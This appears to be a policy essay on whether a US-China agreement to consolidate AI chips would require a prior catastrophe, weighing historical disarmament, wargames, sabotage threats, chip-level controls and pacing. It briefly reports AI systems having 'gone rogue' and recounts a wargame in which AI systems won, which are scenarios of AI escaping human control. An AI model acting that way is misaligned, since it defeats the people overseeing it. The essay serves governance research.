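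In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues broadly agree on the narrower claim that traditional arms control is "ill-suited for AGI". In one of the collection's essays, Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the intrusive inspections that arms control would need. If they are right, less revealing inspections could make an agreement possible without a disaster.

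Two historical cases are hard to explain if states give up powerful technologies only after a catastrophe. The first is President Nixon's decision on 25 November 1969 to renounce biological weapons and destroy the American stockpile. He said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The United States had not lost a war or suffered a biological attack. The nearest thing to a disaster had come the year before in Utah, when nerve gas from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep. Trials over the Pacific had suggested that biological weapons could kill across large areas, but officials thought them slow and unpredictable, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

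That last reason could apply to AI. A leading power might decide to stop research that would soon let weaker states or terrorists build something equally dangerous. In other respects, Nixon's choice was much easier than consolidation. No industry depended on germ weapons, and the government converted part of its main research site, Fort Detrick, to cancer research. Drug companies kept their fermentation tanks, which could also have grown germs for weapons, and no foreign inspectors checked them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose military and commercial secrets. It had been more willing to give up the weapons than to let inspectors into the industry that could make them. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

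South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs soon after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. It joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the bombs' existence in 1993. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. Giving them up also helped South Africa escape its diplomatic isolation. Some historians think that white leaders did not want a black-majority government to inherit the bombs. The case is weaker evidence against the theory than Nixon's decision, because South Africa was not a great power and a sceptic could call the approaching end of apartheid a kind of defeat.

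South Africa's nuclear disarmament resembles consolidation more closely in what happened afterwards. The country kept roughly 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international safeguards and gave inspectors unusually wide access to its sites and records. A government can therefore keep a dangerous material while others check what it does with it. But South Africa's banks and hospitals did not depend on the uranium, whereas companies and public services increasingly rely on the 14.4 million H100-equivalents estimated to be in the United States.

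A defender of the theory could say that neither technology was decisive. But if a technology counts as decisive only when nobody gives it up, the theory is true by definition. The cases better fit a more modest claim, that states give up what they believe they can do without. If so, the size of the shock needed to move them depends on how much they have to give up. In 1969, a staff review and the deaths of some sheep were enough because the United States was giving up little. Consolidation would ask for far more, but states might accept a design that left companies running and exposed fewer secrets without a catastrophe.

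### What leaders believe so far

Sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to leaders' beliefs. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the call has not produced the political will for a treaty, and the AI incidents of 2026 led to no limits on compute.

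Security experts also disagree about the danger, so a president could find a respected expert to support almost any course. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that racing invites catastrophic accidents and war. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster, more transparent race could be safer, because governments are most likely to misjudge each other during the long, uncertain period before AGI. James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive and worries more about individuals and small groups acquiring terrible weapons.

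The two governments have also struggled to discuss the same danger. At their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw the September 2026 dialogue as a possible opening to discuss loss of control, after AI systems had gone rogue, but wrote that "no one should expect the September dialogue to produce an AI treaty".

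Disbelief may not be the only obstacle, however. Vice President Vance said of an American pause, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," and then asked whether China would pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, read this as a problem of assurance. A leader who reasons like Vance might agree to a pause without a disaster if he could be sure that China was pausing too. But Vance's answer does not show that he would, and better inspections would not persuade a leader who saw no danger.

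Scher and colleagues also point out that people could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, surveillance or the use of AI to make weapons. These harms might build up gradually, without any one catastrophe. But they would probably lead people to support milder measures first, because a government can tax companies or restrict surveillance without admitting foreign inspectors.

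### Whether a disaster could come in time

The argument about timing comes mainly from AI safety researchers. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear at levels of capability "where humanity would be unable to recover from failures". To bring about consolidation, a disaster would have to frighten both the US and Chinese governments, yet come from a system too weak to do harm that humanity couldn't recover from. It would also have to leave enough time to negotiate and find the chips.

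A hypothetical example shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a disaster that the world survives and that persuades both governments, and that they would then need two years to put consolidation into force. If uncontrollable AI is five years away, the disaster has to happen in the first three years to help, and the chance of that is 27 per cent. If it is three years away, the disaster has to happen in the first year, and the chance is 10 per cent. Preparation that cut the two years to one would raise these chances to 34 and 19 per cent.

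The sceptics may be right that waiting for a disaster is a poor strategy, but the same reasoning makes preparation more valuable when time is short. Their case is also weaker if something other than a disaster could persuade both governments sooner, such as an experiment that each could repeat.

### What players do in a simulated race

Researchers have used tabletop exercises to explore how officials might behave. The largest published series is RAND's Infinite Potential. Girven, one of the organisers, says RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, by the time the first report appeared in October 2025. A game usually has 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours.

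The scenario closest to a race is called Two Moonshots. Players acting as the US president's advisers learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then hear that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to sacrifice some of the American advantage for an entente, or understanding, with Beijing. Here is how that scenario compares with the two crises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) tested:

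| Scenario | Games | Players | What their choices depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 a game | Whether they feared China or unsafe AI more, and whether the first to reach AGI would keep its lead |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 10 to 16 a game | Whom they blamed for a cyberattack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | Whether AI had transformed the biological threat, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them |

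None of these games could measure how often the United States and China reach a deal, because every player was on the American side. The main findings from the 20 games do not include a call for international control of chips. This only weakly supports the sceptics, since players had to handle an emergency and were not offered a treaty. Two Moonshots is more informative, because some players' existing beliefs about the risk led them to favour an understanding with Beijing before any catastrophe had happened.

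Other games do have a Chinese side. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI developers. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, but these are their own reflections, not a count of successful treaties.

Two games run by the AI Futures Project had opposite results. In one, American leaders were highly competent and alarmed about AI. They led an international pause, and the humans won easily. China had good reason to accept the pause because the United States would otherwise probably have won the race, and China could not persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal. In the other game, only China's leaders were as competent and alarmed, and the AI systems won. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unworried. However, that game began only about nine months before superintelligence,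 and one of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly.

Two games prove very little. The organisers assigned the players the beliefs that decided the outcomes, so neither game tests what would alarm a real president. The games do suggest that the country with the most compute has the most power to start a pause, and therefore that alarm in the US government would matter more than alarm in China's.

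### What a useful forecast would ask

There appears to be no public forecast of consolidation itself, and no current one, with published wording, of a binding agreement between the United States and China to limit compute. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are not a substitute, because they do not cover what governments would do about it.

The wording of such a question would matter a great deal, because the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could count as "an agreement on AI" even though it sets no limits. A better question would be "Before 1 January 2031, will a binding agreement be in force that requires the United States and China to admit foreign inspectors to the data centres holding most of their AI chips?"

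To test the sceptics' claim, forecasters would also need to estimate the chance of an agreement with and without a catastrophe. Suppose they saw a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by that date, a 20 per cent chance of an agreement if it happened and a 1 per cent chance if it did not. The overall chance of an agreement would be about 2.9 per cent, with roughly two-thirds of that coming from the catastrophe scenario. A catastrophe would then be the most likely route to an agreement, but not the only one. To support the sceptics' claim, forecasters would have to put the chance of an agreement without a catastrophe at almost zero.

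### Threatened sabotage

People who think effort should go to something other than consolidation disagree about what that should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain "a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices". They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of it. Their proposal avoids nearly every political obstacle to consolidation, but it would not stop either country from building superintelligence.

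Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a more forceful alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for superintelligence. They might begin with spies who quietly spoil a training run, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if all else failed. Each government would hold back from making a bid because it expected the others to sabotage it. This would not require a treaty, so a US president would not need 67 Senate votes to ratify one.

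Leaders would still have to believe that a rival's project was dangerous enough to justify risking war. They might find this easier to accept than the case for a joint halt, because a general who dismisses runaway AI can still fear Chinese or American dominance. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, the case for attacking a nuclear power's data centres is weak. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders' perceptions could matter more than the facts. A government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was close to a disarming first strike.

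The attacker would also need to know what was happening inside the rival's data centres, and intelligence services cannot reliably find this out. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that would reveal only whether a project complied. A government would still have to grant access, which would raise much of the same dispute over secrets.

Sabotage might not cause much delay either. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the American stock of compute, the rest could still perform 10^28 FLOP in about 80 days, compared with eight days for the full stock. In the AI Futures game with an alarmed China, missiles destroyed much of the world's compute, and Taiwan became more important because a month of its chip production was a larger share of the remaining compute. An attack on data centres could therefore turn into a struggle over Taiwan.

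Mueller notes that covert attacks, such as cyberattacks and assassinations, are hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation may not deter them. He says a state could also discourage an attack by protecting its project so that the attack would fail, or by rewarding the rival for leaving it alone. Protection could mean hiding or hardening sites, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Root finds that adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to his models makes competition worse. Threatening sabotage does not require consent, but it depends on the same distrust that makes consolidation difficult, and it could deepen that distrust.

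### Controls inside the chips

Other writers would put the controls in the chips and leave the chips where they are. The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe how it would work:

1. A secure processor beside each AI chip watches the information going in and out.
2. It checks each job against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and blocks a job that breaks them.
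3. It carries out the check on the spot, so the operator's code and data stay private.
4. If someone tries to open the casing, the chip disables itself.
5. An agreed group of governments can update the rules as knowledge improves.

Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, compares the idea to the part of an iPhone that guards fingerprints and passwords. This design would remove two of the largest objections to consolidation, since owners would not have to move their chips and inspectors would not need to see the work done on them. It might also reassure a government that accepts that the danger is real but doubts its rival's promises.

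Governments would still face the political difficulty of deciding who writes the rules. If China and the United States must both approve an update, either can block one that the other thinks urgent, but if a majority can approve it, both might have to accept rules they oppose. A government might also fear that its rival had hidden a way to shut the chips down. Aarne and Petrie expect ordinary commercial security to fall short, because manufacturers hurry their products to market and design them to resist weaker attackers. They recommend that rival governments review the design together and justify each choice in detail.

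The controls would still require registers and inspectors. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Intelligence agencies would look for secret stocks. Older chips without the controls would have to be managed separately, so they might still need to be consolidated.

The longer built-in controls are delayed, the more chips will lack them. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates for new sales, it will be 16 times as large after three years of developing the controls. If every chip sold from then on has them, only an eighth of the stock will lack them after another 27 months, but that eighth will still be 16 times today's total, minus any chips that have worn out. Built-in controls could make a later agreement much easier, but governments would have to require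 them years before they were ready to halt anything.

### Pacing without custody

Governments could instead agree to slow down while each kept full control of its chips. They might limit how fast the largest training runs grow, or require a testing period between model generations. Companies could keep expanding their services and the United States would not have to give up its lead, so a slowdown would be easier to win support for in Washington than a halt.

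An agreement to slow the growth of training runs might also achieve little. Suppose that the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, and the two governments agree to hold them to threefold. A run 125 times as large as today's would arrive after about 4.4 years instead of three. But if better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, the combined annual growth falls only from 15-fold to ninefold. The capability expected after three years would then arrive after about 3.7, a delay of about eight months. To delay it much longer, governments would have to restrict research too, or set a far stricter limit.

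An agreement to limit pace would avoid the dispute over where chips go but not the dispute over inspectors, because checking the limit would require evidence of what each side's chips were doing. A government that left the agreement would also have its whole stock of chips ready to use. Two governments could start with a pace that each was willing to keep without inspections, but a limit that loose would probably do little to slow a race.

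Vaynman and Volpe propose another kind of agreement without custody. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Firms would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other sellers out of valuable markets. The collection's editors admire the idea but admit that it replaces a technical problem with a political one. The standards also would not by themselves stop a civilian company from training a superintelligence on civilian hardware.

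### A plan before the will

Scher and colleagues reply to the sceptics that work should begin before governments are ready to sign an agreement. They write that when leaders do mobilise, "it is essential to have prepared measures for negotiation and rapid adoption". They also fear that some advances in AI would make monitoring impossible, so a government that waited for political will before developing ways to monitor might find it was too late.

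Smith and colleagues at RAND share some of this reasoning without endorsing consolidation. They expect American policy on AGI to "evolve through crises and specific incidents that demand a response", and conclude that governments should make contingency plans and build the ability to respond to several kinds of emergency. An official could accept that advice and still think that a detailed treaty on chips would prepare for a crisis that may never come.

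The sceptics' best answer is that a plan is valuable only if governments choose it, and a frightened president might choose sabotage, national control or a larger American project instead. In the earlier example with uncontrollable AI three years away, preparation raised the chance of a timely disaster from 10 to 19 per cent. If governments then chose consolidation one time in five, preparation would raise the chance of consolidation by less than two percentage points.

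Whether that is worth the effort depends on what people would otherwise do. Two percentage points would easily justify the work of a few dozen researchers if the alternative were human extinction. They might not justify making consolidation the main demand in official talks if doing so led Beijing or Washington to abandon a useful exchange on testing.

Much of the preparation would also serve other plans. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to know where advanced chips are, if only to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Built-in controls need a registry, and pacing needs a way to check training runs. A sceptic could therefore support counting chips and developing private methods of inspection while expecting consolidation to fail. The disagreement is over whether to spend money and diplomatic effort on steps that only consolidation needs, such as building sites to receive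 chips from smaller owners.
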